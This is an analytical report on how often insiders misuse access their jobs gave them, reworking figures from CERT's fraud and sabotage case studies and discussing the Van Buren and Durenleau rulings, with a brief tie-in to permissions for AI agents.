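# How often insiders misuse access they were entitled to, and what this implies for permissions on AI agents

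## What it means for an insider to use access they were entitled to

In computer security, an insider is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has, or once had, authorized access to an organization's systems or data. Insiders commit fraud, steal information, sabotage systems and look up records they have no work reason to read. Some use the access their job gave them, while others use an account that nobody closed after they left, a colleague's password, or a hidden way in that they built.

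Anyone deciding what to protect needs to know how often each of these happens. The most basic safeguard in a computer system checks whether an account is allowed to do a given thing, and a person misusing their own valid account passes that check. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools and accounts as well as producing text. Agents need permissions to be useful, and they can do harm with those permissions.

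There is no single percentage for how often insiders misuse access they were entitled to. The figure differs between fraud and sabotage, researchers disagree on what "authorized" covers, and in some cases nobody knows how the insider got in.

### Accounts, permissions and a payroll clerk

A payroll clerk's account has permissions, which are system rules that let a given account perform a given action on a given resource. Hers let her read staff records, enter hours and change the bank details to which a salary goes, but not open disciplinary files or release the monthly payments. Each time she tries to do something, the software checks the account, the action and the resource, then allows or refuses the action. If she swaps a colleague's bank details for her own the night before payday, the software allows it, just as it would if the colleague had really changed banks. A permission-only safeguard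 is one that relies entirely on checks like this, which ignore why someone acts.

Two old principles limit what the clerk can do. Least privilege gives each account only the permissions its work requires, so the clerk cannot open the disciplinary files. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone, which is why someone else releases the payments. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends both to every organization and describes how both can fail. When employees change jobs internally, firms tend to add the permissions for the new post and forget to remove those for the old one. Small firms may not have enough people to divide the work.

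In one of the guide's cases, an executive director had access to both his organization's bank accounts and its accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself, changed the payee names in the accounts to those of regular suppliers, and altered the bank statements to match his fake invoices. A court ordered him to repay $400,000 and sentenced him to more than two years in prison. His post entitled him to use both systems, so no permission check stopped the cheques or the bookkeeping entries. A second person reviewing the entries might well have caught him, but that safeguard is limited because insiders can collude. In another of the guide's cases, a clerk at a motor-vehicle department and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years, with one insider taking the money in the car park and another processing the applicants inside.

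### Five routes to the same harm

The clerk could do damage in five ways, and only two of them use access she currently holds in her own name.

| Route | What the insider uses | Example | Authorized misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-needed access | Current access, through their own account, that their work requires | The clerk redirects a colleague's salary to her own bank account. | Yes |
| Excess access | Current access, through their own account, that the employer granted although the work does not require it | Her account also opens the sales team's product plans, and she sells them to a rival. | Yes |
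| Leftover access | Access that still works after the right to it has ended | The firm dismisses her on Friday, forgets to close her account, and she deletes the payroll files on Sunday. | No |
| Another person's access | A colleague's account, or a shared account the insider was not entitled to use | She releases a false payment with her manager's password. | No |
| Bypass | A back door, a technical attack, or an account created without authority | She plants a program that lets her in without a login. | No |

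Authorized misuse is harmful or forbidden use of job-needed or excess access. The five need separate names because they have different remedies. Closing accounts promptly ends leftover access. Trimming permissions removes excess access; Gardner and colleagues mention salespeople who stole products under development that they had no need to see. An employer can't remove job-needed access without also stopping the work.

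Some real cases are hard to classify. Gardner and colleagues describe a network engineer at a retail company who created a remote-access token in the name of a nonexistent employee before the company fired him. A month after his dismissal, he phoned the IT department under the invented name and talked them into activating the token. Some months later he used it to delete virtual machines and mailboxes, at a cost of more than $200,000. He laid the groundwork while still employed, quite possibly with permissions his job had given him. But the classification depends on the access used in the harmful act, and that access belonged to a fictitious person, so the case counts as bypass.

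Permissions that an employee keeps after an internal transfer are harder to classify. If the employer withdrew the right but failed to switch off the permission, the access is leftover. If nobody reviewed the permission, the employer has tacitly consented to it, and "excess" is the better word. Case summaries seldom give enough detail to tell which applies, and they often don't show whether access was excess or needed for the job either. The executive director, for example, clearly needed to issue cheques, but whether he also needed to edit the ledger depends on how one thinks his job should have been set up.

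### How a definition can settle the answer in advance

Much of the evidence on insiders comes from CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). SEI has studied insiders since 2001 and has a database of more than 3,000 incidents. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a CERT report on fraud in financial firms, defines a malicious insider as someone who "has or had authorized access" and who intentionally "exceeded or misused that access" in a way that harmed the organization's information or systems. SEI's current definition, on its *Insider Threat* page, keeps "has or had" but drops the requirement of intent. According to the same page, "All insider incidents involve misuse of authorized access to an organization's critical assets."

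Taken literally, that sentence means that 100 percent of insiders misuse authorized access, and no case could lower the figure. By that reading, the engineer with the fictitious employee is an insider because he once had authorized access, and his attack was therefore a misuse of authorized access. The sentence is harmless enough as a description of who insiders are, but it is a mistake to quote it as a finding about how they get in.

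CERT's own publications use the phrase in different senses. Gardner and colleagues list "misuse of authorized access" as one of seven types of incident, alongside fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property, espionage, workplace violence and unintentional incidents, so the phrase must have a much narrower meaning there. Cummings and colleagues use a meaning somewhere in between. They report that insiders used "some form of authorized access" in more than half of their cases, but they count both current access and access that the employer had since withdrawn, for instance after a change of job. In the table's terms, their figure covers job-needed, excess and leftover access.

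Other bodies define the insider in much the same way. In a note on changes to its own terms, Britain's National Protective Security Authority reports that a quick review of the literature found most definitions are based on access and leave out exploitation or malice. That is reasonable for a security department deciding whom to consider, but it doesn't help measure the routes insiders use, because everyone in the sample has access by definition. Measuring routes requires knowing which access each person held when they acted and which access they used.

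### Working out the share

Suppose a researcher has a set of insider incidents and sorts them into three piles. Let *A* be the number in which the insider used current access through their own account, whether job-needed or excess. Let *N* be the number in which the insider is known to have used some other route, and *U* the number in which the route is unknown. The share of authorized misuse among incidents with a known route is

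*A* / (*A* + *N*)

The unknown cases could in principle all belong to one pile or all to the other, which gives a floor and a ceiling:

lower bound = *A* / (*A* + *N* + *U*)

upper bound = (*A* + *U*) / (*A* + *N* + *U*)

In an invented example of 100 incidents, 48 involve the insider's own current access, 22 involve another route, and 30 are unknown. The share involving the insider's own current access is 48 percent if none of the unknown cases do, about 69 percent if the unknown cases split like the known ones (48 out of 70), and 78 percent if all of them do. The same data could therefore be described as "just under half", "about two thirds" or "nearly four fifths".

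The 69 percent is right for the whole set only if the unknown cases split as the known ones do, and they may not. Investigators can probably establish the route more easily when an insider used their own account, which leaves their name in the logs, than when the insider borrowed a password and either left a colleague's name there or wiped the logs. If so, the share of authorized access would be higher among the known cases than in the full set. CERT's coding procedure does at least track missing information. According to Cummings and colleagues, the database flags blank fields, and the coder must either find the answer or mark the item as unknown. A published percentage is hard to use without an explanation of how those items were handled.

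The bounds also cover only the incidents in the collection. Cummings and colleagues drew their cases from Secret Service files, nearly all ending in conviction, and they warn that such cases may not be typical. Victims often decline to pursue an insider because the case is hard to prove, the sum is small, the likely sentence is mild or the publicity would hurt. Misuse of authorized access can also go undetected because it can look exactly like ordinary work, and no formula corrects the bounds for undetected cases.

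The measured rate of misuse also depends on what counts as one incident. Gardner and colleagues describe a financial analyst whose coworkers thought he was hard-working. He came in every Sunday, copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a flash drive and sold them in batches for $500. Over two years he took more than two million records. He is one case in a database, but a study that counted each misuse separately would give him roughly a hundred times the weight.

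The share of *insider incidents* that involve authorized misuse differs from the share of *all breaches* that do. The guide by Gardner and colleagues cites a 2017 survey of American organizations in which known or suspected insiders accounted for 20 percent of electronic crimes. If the invented 69 percent applied to those insider crimes, authorized misuse would make up about 14 percent of all electronic crimes (0.20 × 0.69). "Most insiders use valid access" and "most attacks come from outside" can both be true, though people regularly quote one as if it refuted the other.

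### Van Buren: a search the system allowed and the employer forbade

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what "authorized" means in almost exactly the payroll clerk's situation. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took the recording to the sheriff's office. It reached the FBI, which set up a test. Albo offered Van Buren around $5,000 to look up a woman's licence plate in the state's law-enforcement database. He was to say that he had met her at a strip club and wanted to know whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the plate from his patrol-car computer with his own valid credentials, although he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes.

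Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". It defines the second as using authorized access to obtain or alter information that one is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". A jury convicted him, the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three.

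Both sides agreed that Van Buren had logged in with authorization and was entitled to look up licence plates for his work. They disagreed about the word "so" in the statute's definition. The government took it to mean "in that manner or in those circumstances", which would make entitlement depend on any limit the employer had clearly stated, including a limit on purpose. On that reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening it again to help with a job application to a competitor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, held that "so" refers back to the only manner the definition has already mentioned, which is using a computer one is authorized to access. Under this provision, a worker therefore commits an offence by getting into a folder that is closed to them, but not by opening one they are allowed to open, whatever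 their reason.

The government objected that "so" adds nothing on this reading. Barrett answered that the word prevents, for example, an employee who downloads restricted personnel files from arguing in defence that the human resources department would have handed over paper copies on request.

Several other considerations pointed the same way for the majority:

- The ban on access "without authorization" turns on whether a person can get into the computer at all, and it would be odd for its companion clause to turn on motive. Barrett called both "a gates-up-or-down inquiry".
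- The Act's definitions of "damage" and "loss", for civil suits, concern technical harms such as corrupted files. Van Buren's search corrupted nothing.
- A 1984 forerunner of the law did mention using access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress took those words out.
- If breaking a computer-use policy were a crime, so would be reading the news on an office computer, and millions of people would be criminals.

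Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, focused on the word "entitled". The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) summarizes the dissent as saying that a person is entitled to do something only when the proper grounds for it exist, and a bribe is not among the grounds for a police search. Similarly, in property law, someone who has permission to enter land for one purpose but enters it for another is a trespasser. In a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, Thomas also compared Van Buren to a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. The majority conceded that the government might have a point if "exceeds authorized access" were undefined and read in its ordinary sense, but replied that Congress had supplied a definition, which courts must follow. The justices did not split along the usual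 political lines, and Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, thought the line-up was probably the most notable thing about the decision.

The justices' disagreement doesn't affect how to count Van Buren's search, because both sides said that the database let him run it and that his department's policy forbade it. Authorized misuse is use that a system permits but an employer does not. His search was a clear case, made with access he needed for his job. The dissent's notion of authorization is close to an employer's, while the majority's is close to how permission software works. CERT's older phrase, "exceeded or misused", combines the two, but in the Court's sense Van Buren misused his access and did not exceed it.

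The ruling interprets only one clause of one statute, so much of this conduct is still unlawful under other laws. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who is allowed to open business records for billing but takes them to sell to a competitor. That employee does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but laws on trade secrets, wire fraud, health records or espionage may still apply, depending on the data. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers can put information off limits under the Act, or whether a contract or written policy can too. Breaking a rule that limits computers to business use is not a crime under the Act, because the rule restricts only the purpose of use, but a rule that closes a games folder to everyone might conceivably be treated differently, even if the folder has no lock.

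### When the account belongs to somebody else

A later case took up that open question. Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager at a debt-collection firm, was at home with COVID in January 2021 when she urgently needed a password to renew one of the firm's licences. She gave her login to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who signed in as Durenleau at the office, opened a spreadsheet of passwords and passed on the one she needed. The next day Badaczewski logged in the same way and emailed her the whole spreadsheet. Company policy forbade sharing credentials for any reason, and the firm sued both women. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for the women in October 2025, in an opinion reproduced in NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025). Because both were current employees and neither had hacked anything, the court considered their access authorized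 despite the company's policies. The judges distinguished the case from that of a contractor who logged in after his dismissal, which another court had treated as access without authorization. The firm argued that appeals courts had treated the use of a colleague's password as unauthorized in earlier opinions. *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026. The refusal leaves the ruling standing without endorsing it.

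In the table of routes, Badaczewski's logins are listed under another person's access, even though Durenleau had agreed to them. A court can therefore treat an act as authorized even when it does not count as authorized misuse, so legal outcomes are a poor guide to sorting cases. The firm's software registered only Durenleau's account and the correct password. Permission checks can accept a borrowed login as easily as the account owner's own, so other kinds of insider harm can get past them too.

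Courts have begun to face a version of this problem with AI agents, which often work inside a person's account at that person's request. In March 2026 a federal district court barred the AI company Perplexity from letting its browser agent shop on Amazon for users, on the ground that Amazon had revoked its permission. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order in August because, the JOLT Digest at Harvard reports, it thought the user, not Perplexity, likely "accesses" Amazon's computers. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges did not decide whether the access was authorized.

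## Fraud in financial firms: the 2004 and 2012 case studies

The Insider Threat Study began as a joint project of CERT and the U.S. Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. The researchers gathered about 150 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in American critical infrastructure and reported on them partly by industry. The first industry report, published in August 2004, covered banking and finance. In 2012, CERT published another report on the industry, using newer cases. Both reports deal mostly with fraud. One would expect misuse of authorized access to be common in this industry, since bank staff can do little work without handling money and account records.

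### How the researchers chose and coded their cases

Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004), in *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector*, drew cases from the Secret Service's computer-fraud investigations and from public reports, which they found by searching LexisNexis and Google for news stories and court databases for criminal cases. They included incidents in which a current or former employee or contractor intentionally exceeded or misused an authorized level of access in a way that affected the security of the organization's data, systems or daily business. They also included illegal attempts that failed.

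For each case, the researchers answered several hundred questions about the insider, the technical steps, the discovery and the aftermath. They worked backwards from the first harm to the moment the insider had the idea. Most of the answers came from investigative reports, court records and news articles. They also interviewed two insiders, along with representatives of eight companies and 17 police or prosecuting agencies.

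The study covers only cases that reached a newspaper, a court or the Secret Service, and it "can say nothing about cases not known or reported".

For the 2012 study, Cummings and colleagues started with Secret Service files, then looked for more on each case in press reports, court records and interviews with investigators. They included only frauds that involved information technology, which excluded quite a few bank tellers who had taken cash from their drawers and falsified the balance. Those thefts are among the clearest abuses of a trusted job, though computer permissions don't control access to a cash drawer. The researchers also kept only cases with enough behavioural and technical detail to code, which makes the coding more reliable but probably favours frauds that investigators had managed to reconstruct.

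### The 2004 figures

The banking study covers 23 incidents by 26 insiders at banks, credit unions, investment firms, credit bureaus and similar companies. Fifteen of the incidents were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage. Losses ranged from $168 to more than $691 million. With only 23 incidents, a single one changes any percentage by more than four points.

| What the insiders did or had | Share of incidents | Incidents out of 23 |
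|---|---|---|
| Used simple, legitimate user commands | 87% | 20 |
| Were authorized users with active accounts at the time | 78% | 18 |
| Exploited, or tried to exploit, weaknesses in applications, processes or procedures | 70% | 16 |
| Exploited weaknesses in the design of hardware, software or the network | 61% | 14 |
| Used their own username and password | 43% | 10 |
| Used someone else's account, an unattended terminal or social engineering | 26% | 6 |

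(Randazzo and colleagues give the last two counts themselves. The others follow from the percentages.)

In the top two rows, the 87 percent describes the commands and the 78 percent describes the person's status, so neither is the share of authorized misuse. One information systems specialist logged in on the evening of his dismissal and entered UNIX commands until the system shut down. Typing commands like those takes no hacking, but he had lost the right to use the system. Similarly, someone with an active account can still commit the fraud at a colleague's unlocked computer.

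A business-rule check is a test, in software or office procedure, of whether a transaction makes sense, such as whether a loan has its supporting documents or a refund matches a sale. An authorized override lets somebody waive the test. An employee who notices that a rule is missing, or that nobody questions overrides, can commit fraud using only actions the account is allowed to perform.

Cummings and colleagues reconcile the 61 percent figure for design weaknesses with the 87 percent figure for simple commands. In their summary of the earlier study, they say the insiders tended to exploit design flaws in the systems that enforced business rules or policies. Randazzo and colleagues found no evidence that any insider had scanned a computer system for vulnerabilities beforehand. Only two incidents involved a script or program, and three involved disguising the source of network traffic or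 flooding a target with requests.

### Whose login was it?

The 2004 study's closest measure of authorized misuse is the number of insiders who used their own username and password, which was ten. Randazzo and colleagues had data on this for only 18 of the 23 incidents. They report 43 percent (10 of 23) in the main text and 56 percent (10 of 18) in a footnote. These 18 incidents may not be the same 18 in which the insider had an active account.

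With *A* = 10, *N* = 8 and *U* = 5, the bounds are:

lower bound = 10 / 23 = 43 percent

share of known cases = 10 / 18 = 56 percent

upper bound = (10 + 5) / 23 = 65 percent

The published 43 percent is therefore the lowest value consistent with the data. The same arithmetic for the bottom row of the table gives a minimum of 26 percent and a maximum of 48 percent, with 33 percent among known cases.

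Even the lower bound is slightly too high as a measure of authorized misuse, because a person can use their own login after losing the right to it. In five incidents the insider was not an authorized user with an active account. If all five had got in with their own old passwords, only five of the ten would remain, or 22 percent, but this logical minimum is unlikely. In one case, a credit union disabled a dismissed administrator's account but left his remote access open and failed to change the root password, which gives full control of a system. He used both to take the system down for three days, so he probably isn't one of the ten.

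Including the four sabotage cases, by contrast, may lower the share of incidents in which insiders used their own login. Randazzo and colleagues don't split the login figures by type of crime, but if none of the saboteurs used their own login, then at least ten of the other 19 insiders' incidents (53 percent) involved the insider's own login. Poor password habits add some further doubt, because a log entry under someone's name is weak evidence of who acted when others may know the password. One firm gave employees default passwords that were widely known to be their office numbers, and at others several people shared a password.

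The 78 percent figure, for insiders with active accounts, was repeated more widely than the 43 percent figure, for insiders who used their own logins. The U.S. Secret Service's press release for the study, *Secret Service and Cert Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report Analyzing Insider Threats*, gives the figures for legitimate commands and active accounts but omits the one for own logins. The study itself is also a little imprecise on this point. In discussing detection, Randazzo and colleagues describe simple commands, entered through the insider's own account, as characteristic of most of their cases. Insiders used their own logins in only ten of the 23 cases, which is a slim majority of the 18 with active accounts but not of the total.

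### What "Authorized Use" counts in the 2012 study

Cummings and colleagues examined 80 frauds dating from 2005 onwards, 67 of which were committed by insiders. For informal comparison, they included 13 committed by outsiders with no malicious insider involved.

The study labelled a case "Authorized Use" if the person carried out business operations in keeping with their normal duties and used no technical attack. Fifty-seven of the 80 cases, or 71 percent, fit this label. In 52 of them, the person used "some form of previously authorized access". In the other five, the person got round an authorized process by non-technical means. More than one insider, for instance, altered bank statements to hide fraudulent transfers and then hand-delivered the statements to customers.

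The 71 percent covers more than insiders who misused their access. The 80 cases in the denominator include the 13 outsiders, and the 57 in the numerator include the five bypasses. Cummings and colleagues don't say how many of the 57 were outsiders, but they report that seven of the external attackers used non-technical methods, so some of those seven may be among the 57.

| Assumption | Insider cases | Share of the 67 insiders |
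|---|---|---|
| All 57 "Authorized Use" cases were insiders | 57 | 85% |
| All 52 cases of past or present access were insiders | 52 | 78% |
| Seven of those 52 were outsiders | 45 | 67% |
| Thirteen of those 52 were outsiders | 39 | 58% |

So between 58 and 78 percent of the insiders used access they held or had once held. The higher figure is the more natural reading, because CERT defines an insider as a person who has or had authorized access, which means none of the 52 should be outsiders.

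The study's figures on collusion show how easy it is to confuse the two denominators. Cummings and colleagues write that 13 of "all insider cases", or 16 percent, involved collusion. Thirteen is 16 percent of 80, but it is 19 percent of the 67 insiders and 25 percent of the 53 insiders for whom the researchers knew whether there was collusion.

The 52 cases also include people whose access had been withdrawn. One of the study's programmers may be among them. Shortly after her dismissal, she talked someone into reactivating her remote-access account and used it for sabotage. Since nobody has published a split between current and withdrawn access, 78 percent is the maximum share for misuse of authorized access, and the category gives no minimum.

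The true figure may be fairly close to the upper bound, because these frauds often went on for years, and a former employee can seldom rely on an old account for that long. In seven of the eight cases that Cummings and colleagues describe in detail, a current employee seems to have used access that came with the job. But they chose those cases as illustrations, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common this is.

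The exception among the eight was a lead software developer at a credit card company. Customers earned reward points, but the software stopped corporate accounts from earning any because they spent so much. The developer had a valid account of his own throughout the fraud, but he guessed a co-worker's password and used that account to install a back door, which let him link his personal accounts to other companies' corporate cards. He collected about 46 million points and turned some of them into $300,000 before the company's fraud investigators caught him.

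### Two frauds, step by step

Randazzo and colleagues open their study with two credit-union employees who, starting in the autumn of 1996, took money to improve people's credit reports. The employees were allowed to alter reports when the credit union received new information. Over several months they removed bad marks and added fictitious good ones, and the losses came to more than $215,000.

The second fraud comes from the 2012 study. An accountant at a certified public accounting firm did her work well, and her employer put her in sole charge of the accounts of two client companies. One was a staffing agency that her supervisor owned. She added a fake employee to the agency's payroll and paid herself through that identity over six years. She also issued fraudulent cheques on the agency's behalf several times and deposited them in her own accounts.

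Neither study describes the software involved, so the middle column below is an inference from what each person's job allowed.

| Step | Result of the permission check | What made it fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A credit-union employee opens a person's credit report. | Allowed: the job involves updating reports. | Somebody has paid for the change. |
| The employee deletes a negative entry. | Allowed: staff do this when a correction arrives. | No correction has arrived. |
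| The employee adds a favourable entry. | Allowed, for the same reason. | The entry is fictitious. |
| The accountant adds a worker to the payroll. | Allowed: she runs the client's accounts. | The worker doesn't exist. |
| She pays the worker's wages. | Allowed: paying staff is part of the job. | The money goes to her. |
| She issues a cheque. | Allowed, for the same reason. | She deposits it in her own account. |

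Every step in these frauds would pass a permission check. To stop the credit-union pair, the software would have had to compare each change with the information that was supposed to justify it. Requiring a second employee's approval might not have helped, since the pair were working together. The accountant's fraud looks easier to prevent, because somebody who knew the agency's workers could have read through the payroll once a year. However, her employer had given her sole responsibility for the account, and new names on a staffing agency's payroll are hardly suspicious in themselves.

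The accountant's supervisor discovered the theft by accident. While preparing to buy a house, the supervisor noticed that a large sum was missing from one of the agency's accounts. The accountant confessed. She had stolen more than $100,000, most of it for daily expenses and credit card debt, and had already paid back about $23,000. The court sentenced her to 15 months in prison and ordered her to repay the remaining $77,000.

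Better-designed permissions would have stopped some of the other frauds. A loan processor at a bank took out two legitimate loans from her employer, totaling $39,000. Her job let her read and change any loan record, including her own. She raised the loan amounts several times, withdrew the difference and ended up with about $112,000. No loan processor needs to edit her own loan, so her access was excessive, and a rule blocking staff from their own records would have been enough to stop her. Cummings and colleagues recommend tightly limiting what employees can do to their own and their immediate families' accounts. They thought these controls, or scripts that alert fraud specialists, would have worked in several of their cases.

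Senior staff are harder to restrict in this way. Of the 61 insiders whose role the researchers knew, 31 were managers, vice presidents, supervisors or bank officers. The median loss from a manager's fraud was $200,106, compared with $112,188 for other employees, and managers' frauds lasted an average of 33 months, compared with 18. Some managers had subordinates carry out parts of the scheme, largely without the subordinates' knowledge. Such a case hardly fits the five routes. The account belongs to an honest employee who is authorized to use it and believes the instruction is legitimate, so a permission check would not block the action.

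### How the firms found out

In the 2012 study, an average of 32 months passed between the start of a fraud and its discovery. The researchers could establish the full timeline, from hiring to the police report, for 47 insiders. On average, these insiders had worked for their employer for more than five years before they began to steal. After discovering the fraud, the victims took nearly five months to call in law enforcement.

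The 32 months may overstate how long a typical fraud lasted. In the same study, Cummings and colleagues also give durations for 61 cases, which may include some of the outsiders. The 18 frauds that involved personal data lasted 19 months on average and the 43 that didn't lasted 27, for an overall average of about 25 months. The medians for the two groups were lower, at 6 and 19 months, because a few very long frauds pull the averages up. Long frauds tended to consist of many small thefts. Every fraud that lasted 32 months or more and had a known number of thefts involved at least 18, and the highest count was 756 thefts in 47 months.

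Audits were the most common means of detection, uncovering 41 percent of the frauds "where detection methods were known". That information was missing for 45 percent of the 80 cases, so the 41 percent represents about 18 frauds out of 44. Those 18 are about 23 percent of all 80 cases, close to the 22 percent that Randazzo and colleagues reported for auditing and monitoring in 2004, which was a share of all 23 incidents. Comparing the published figures directly would wrongly suggest that audits had become nearly twice as effective.

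In the 2012 study, other non-technical means, such as customers' complaints and co-workers' suspicions, accounted for 39 percent of discoveries. Fraud-monitoring software and systems accounted for 6 percent, or about three cases. Fellow employees made more than half of the discoveries, and none of them worked in IT.

The 6 percent figure covers only frauds that got through, so it doesn't show how many the software stopped. Cummings and colleagues point out in the written study that software may have stopped many frauds before they did any damage, and those would never have reached the Secret Service's files. They also suggest that some victims may have collected useful data without the tools to connect it, or had IT staff who were too busy to look. Trzeciak (2013) is less cautious in *Illicit Cyber Activity Involving Fraud*, a CERT presentation of the same results, and says that the technology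 seems to have been "either ineffective or absent".

In both studies, detection often depended on someone outside the security department noticing that money was missing. Customers detected 35 percent of the 2004 incidents, but firms could be slow to act on their complaints. One temporary bank employee, whose job was to put large cash deposits in the vault, stole 12 deposit bags in three months by replacing them with fakes. All 12 customers complained that their money hadn't reached their accounts, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint, when more than $92,000 was gone. It then worked out the scheme from surveillance footage and transaction logs.

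System logs are much more useful for identifying a culprit than for detecting the incident. In 74 percent of the incidents in the 2004 study, investigators used system logs to identify the insider after they knew something had happened. One credit card account manager changed the address on a customer's account, had a new card and PIN sent to his home, withdrew cash and then restored the original details. A loss-prevention administrator noticed the odd transactions, and the audit logs still showed the changes. Randazzo and colleagues point out that most intrusion detection tools are not designed to catch simple commands entered from the insider's own account.

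Audits have weaknesses of their own. One insider told the researchers that he avoided the ends of months and quarters because auditors were most active then, and that "the end of the year was really hot". At an investment bank, a foreign currency trader hid more than $600 million in losses for about five years. He had written much of the software that recorded and checked the trades. The bank's auditors raised concerns, but they reported to the trader's supervisor, who told them to stop in case the trader became frustrated and quit.

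CERT's detection figures differ quite a bit from those of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), which regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and many industries. According to Brady Ware's *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights*, an accounting firm's summary, tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audits 15 percent and management reviews 13 percent, and the typical scheme ran for 12 months. The figures differ partly because the ACFE would count as tips much of what CERT files under complaints and suspicions, and because a typical duration is usually shorter than an average one such as CERT's. The ACFE also includes frauds that involve no computer misuse. Neither collection suggests that firms catch many of these people through automated controls.

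### Later figures from CERT

CERT has kept adding cases, but its later work on financial fraud hasn't produced a better figure for authorized misuse. *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) draws on a collection of more than 1,600 incidents, in which fraud at financial firms makes up 26 percent of the victim records. A summary table describes the typical fraudster as a current employee in a non-technical job. Under "Method(s)", the table lists only "Authorized access", without giving a percentage or the number of unknown cases, or distinguishing current from withdrawn access.

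The presentation isn't an independent check on the earlier studies either, because at least two of its examples appear to come from the 2004 study. One is a foreign currency trader who had to pay $700 million in restitution. The other is a systems administrator who bet that his employer's share price would fall and then planted a logic bomb (hidden code set to do damage at a chosen time). In an interview with the payments company Bottomline, Miller described the collection as one of incidents at the US federal level, which suggests that it leans towards serious prosecuted crime, as the earlier samples did.

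Two of the newer figures are notably higher than before. The time from the start of a fraud to its detection has risen to 42 months, according to one of Miller's slides. Another slide gives the average length of a fraud as 38.1 months, but the first figure seems to refer to financial firms and the second to all industries. Collusion has also risen. Among frauds where the researchers knew whether there was an accomplice, 34 percent involved one, compared with 25 percent in the 2012 sample. Most of the accomplices were outsiders, such as people who bought stolen customer data. Insiders colluded with each other in 13 percent of those frauds, and this kind of collusion can defeat a requirement for a second person's approval.

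## Sabotage in critical infrastructure: the 2005 study and two recent prosecutions

Someone committing fraud at work usually needs to keep the job, because the money comes in over months or years. A saboteur may need access only once, and often wants it just after losing the job. So we would expect sabotage to involve misuse of current access less often than fraud does.

*Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), the second report of the Insider Threat Study, covers 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002. The researchers found them in much the same way as the banking cases and included only those in which the insider mainly wanted to damage the organization or harm a particular person. Nearly two thirds of the victim organizations were in information and telecommunications. Four were in banking and finance, and these are probably the four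 sabotage cases already counted in the 2004 report.

### People who had mostly left

At the time of the incident, 59 percent of the insiders were former employees or contractors. Of these, 48 percent had been fired, 38 percent had resigned and 7 percent had been laid off. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent of all the incidents, and the most common trigger was dismissal.

Eighty-six percent of the insiders held technical posts, most often as system administrators or programmers. When hiring them, employers gave 57 percent of the insiders administrator access and another 33 percent some other kind of privileged access. By the time of the incident, 85 percent of those given administrator access at hiring were no longer authorized to have it.

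The 85 percent includes some people who still had a right to use the system. The percentages fit a group of 26 administrators, of whom 22 had lost their original level of access. Seventeen of the 22 had left and had no right to access the system. Three still worked there with reduced access, and two had left but kept limited access with their former employer's permission. The 60 percent figure for other privileged users even includes someone whose employer had raised their access to administrator level.

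### Who still had access

The study's central breakdown covers all the insiders, whatever access they started with.

| Insider's access at the time of the incident | Share | Approximate number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The insider had authorized access | 43% | 21 |
| The employer had disabled the insider's access | 31% | 15 |
| The insider had left, but the employer had not disabled the access | 26% | 13 |

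(Keeney and colleagues give only the percentages. The counts assume that they had this information for all 49 incidents.)

In the banking study, 78 percent of the incidents involved authorized users with active accounts, so fraud and sabotage do differ as expected.

The 43 percent with authorized access and the 41 percent who still worked for the organization are not identical groups. The two former employees who were allowed to keep limited access presumably belong only to the first. Conversely, a UNIX network administrator lost his accounts and remote access after a reprimand, while he was still on the staff. When he came in the next business day to resign, he got to some restricted workstations, logged in as root and planted code that several days later deleted every file on three servers.

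The 31 percent whose employers had disabled their access are harder to picture, since they evidently got in anyway. Keeney and colleagues describe several ways of doing so:

- A company disabled a software engineer's access just before firing him, but he had connected from home earlier in the week and the connection was still open. He couldn't have made a new one. He used the old one to delete critical manufacturing files, which cost the company over four hours of production.
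- A team that maintained clients' websites shared passwords for testing. After the company fired one member and disabled his access, he logged in as his supervisor and defaced the sites.
- Before his dismissal, another insider had created remote-access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president, none of whom knew about them. He logged in through these accounts for two weeks before he attacked.

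The engineer used leftover access, the website worker used another person's access, and the third man used a bypass. Disabling an account therefore doesn't guarantee that the employer has closed every way in.

### Which accounts they used

Keeney and colleagues also recorded the accounts that insiders used in their attacks. Thirty percent used their own username and password, 33 percent used someone else's, and 20 percent used an account they had created without authorization. Fifteen percent used a group account, such as one shared by administrators, and 13 percent used a company account.

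These figures add up to 111 percent because some insiders (13 percent, according to the study) used more than one kind of account. If each of them used exactly two kinds, the categories together cover 98 percent of the incidents (111 − 13). Adding the 33 percent and the 20 percent to get the share who used an account that wasn't theirs would count some people twice.

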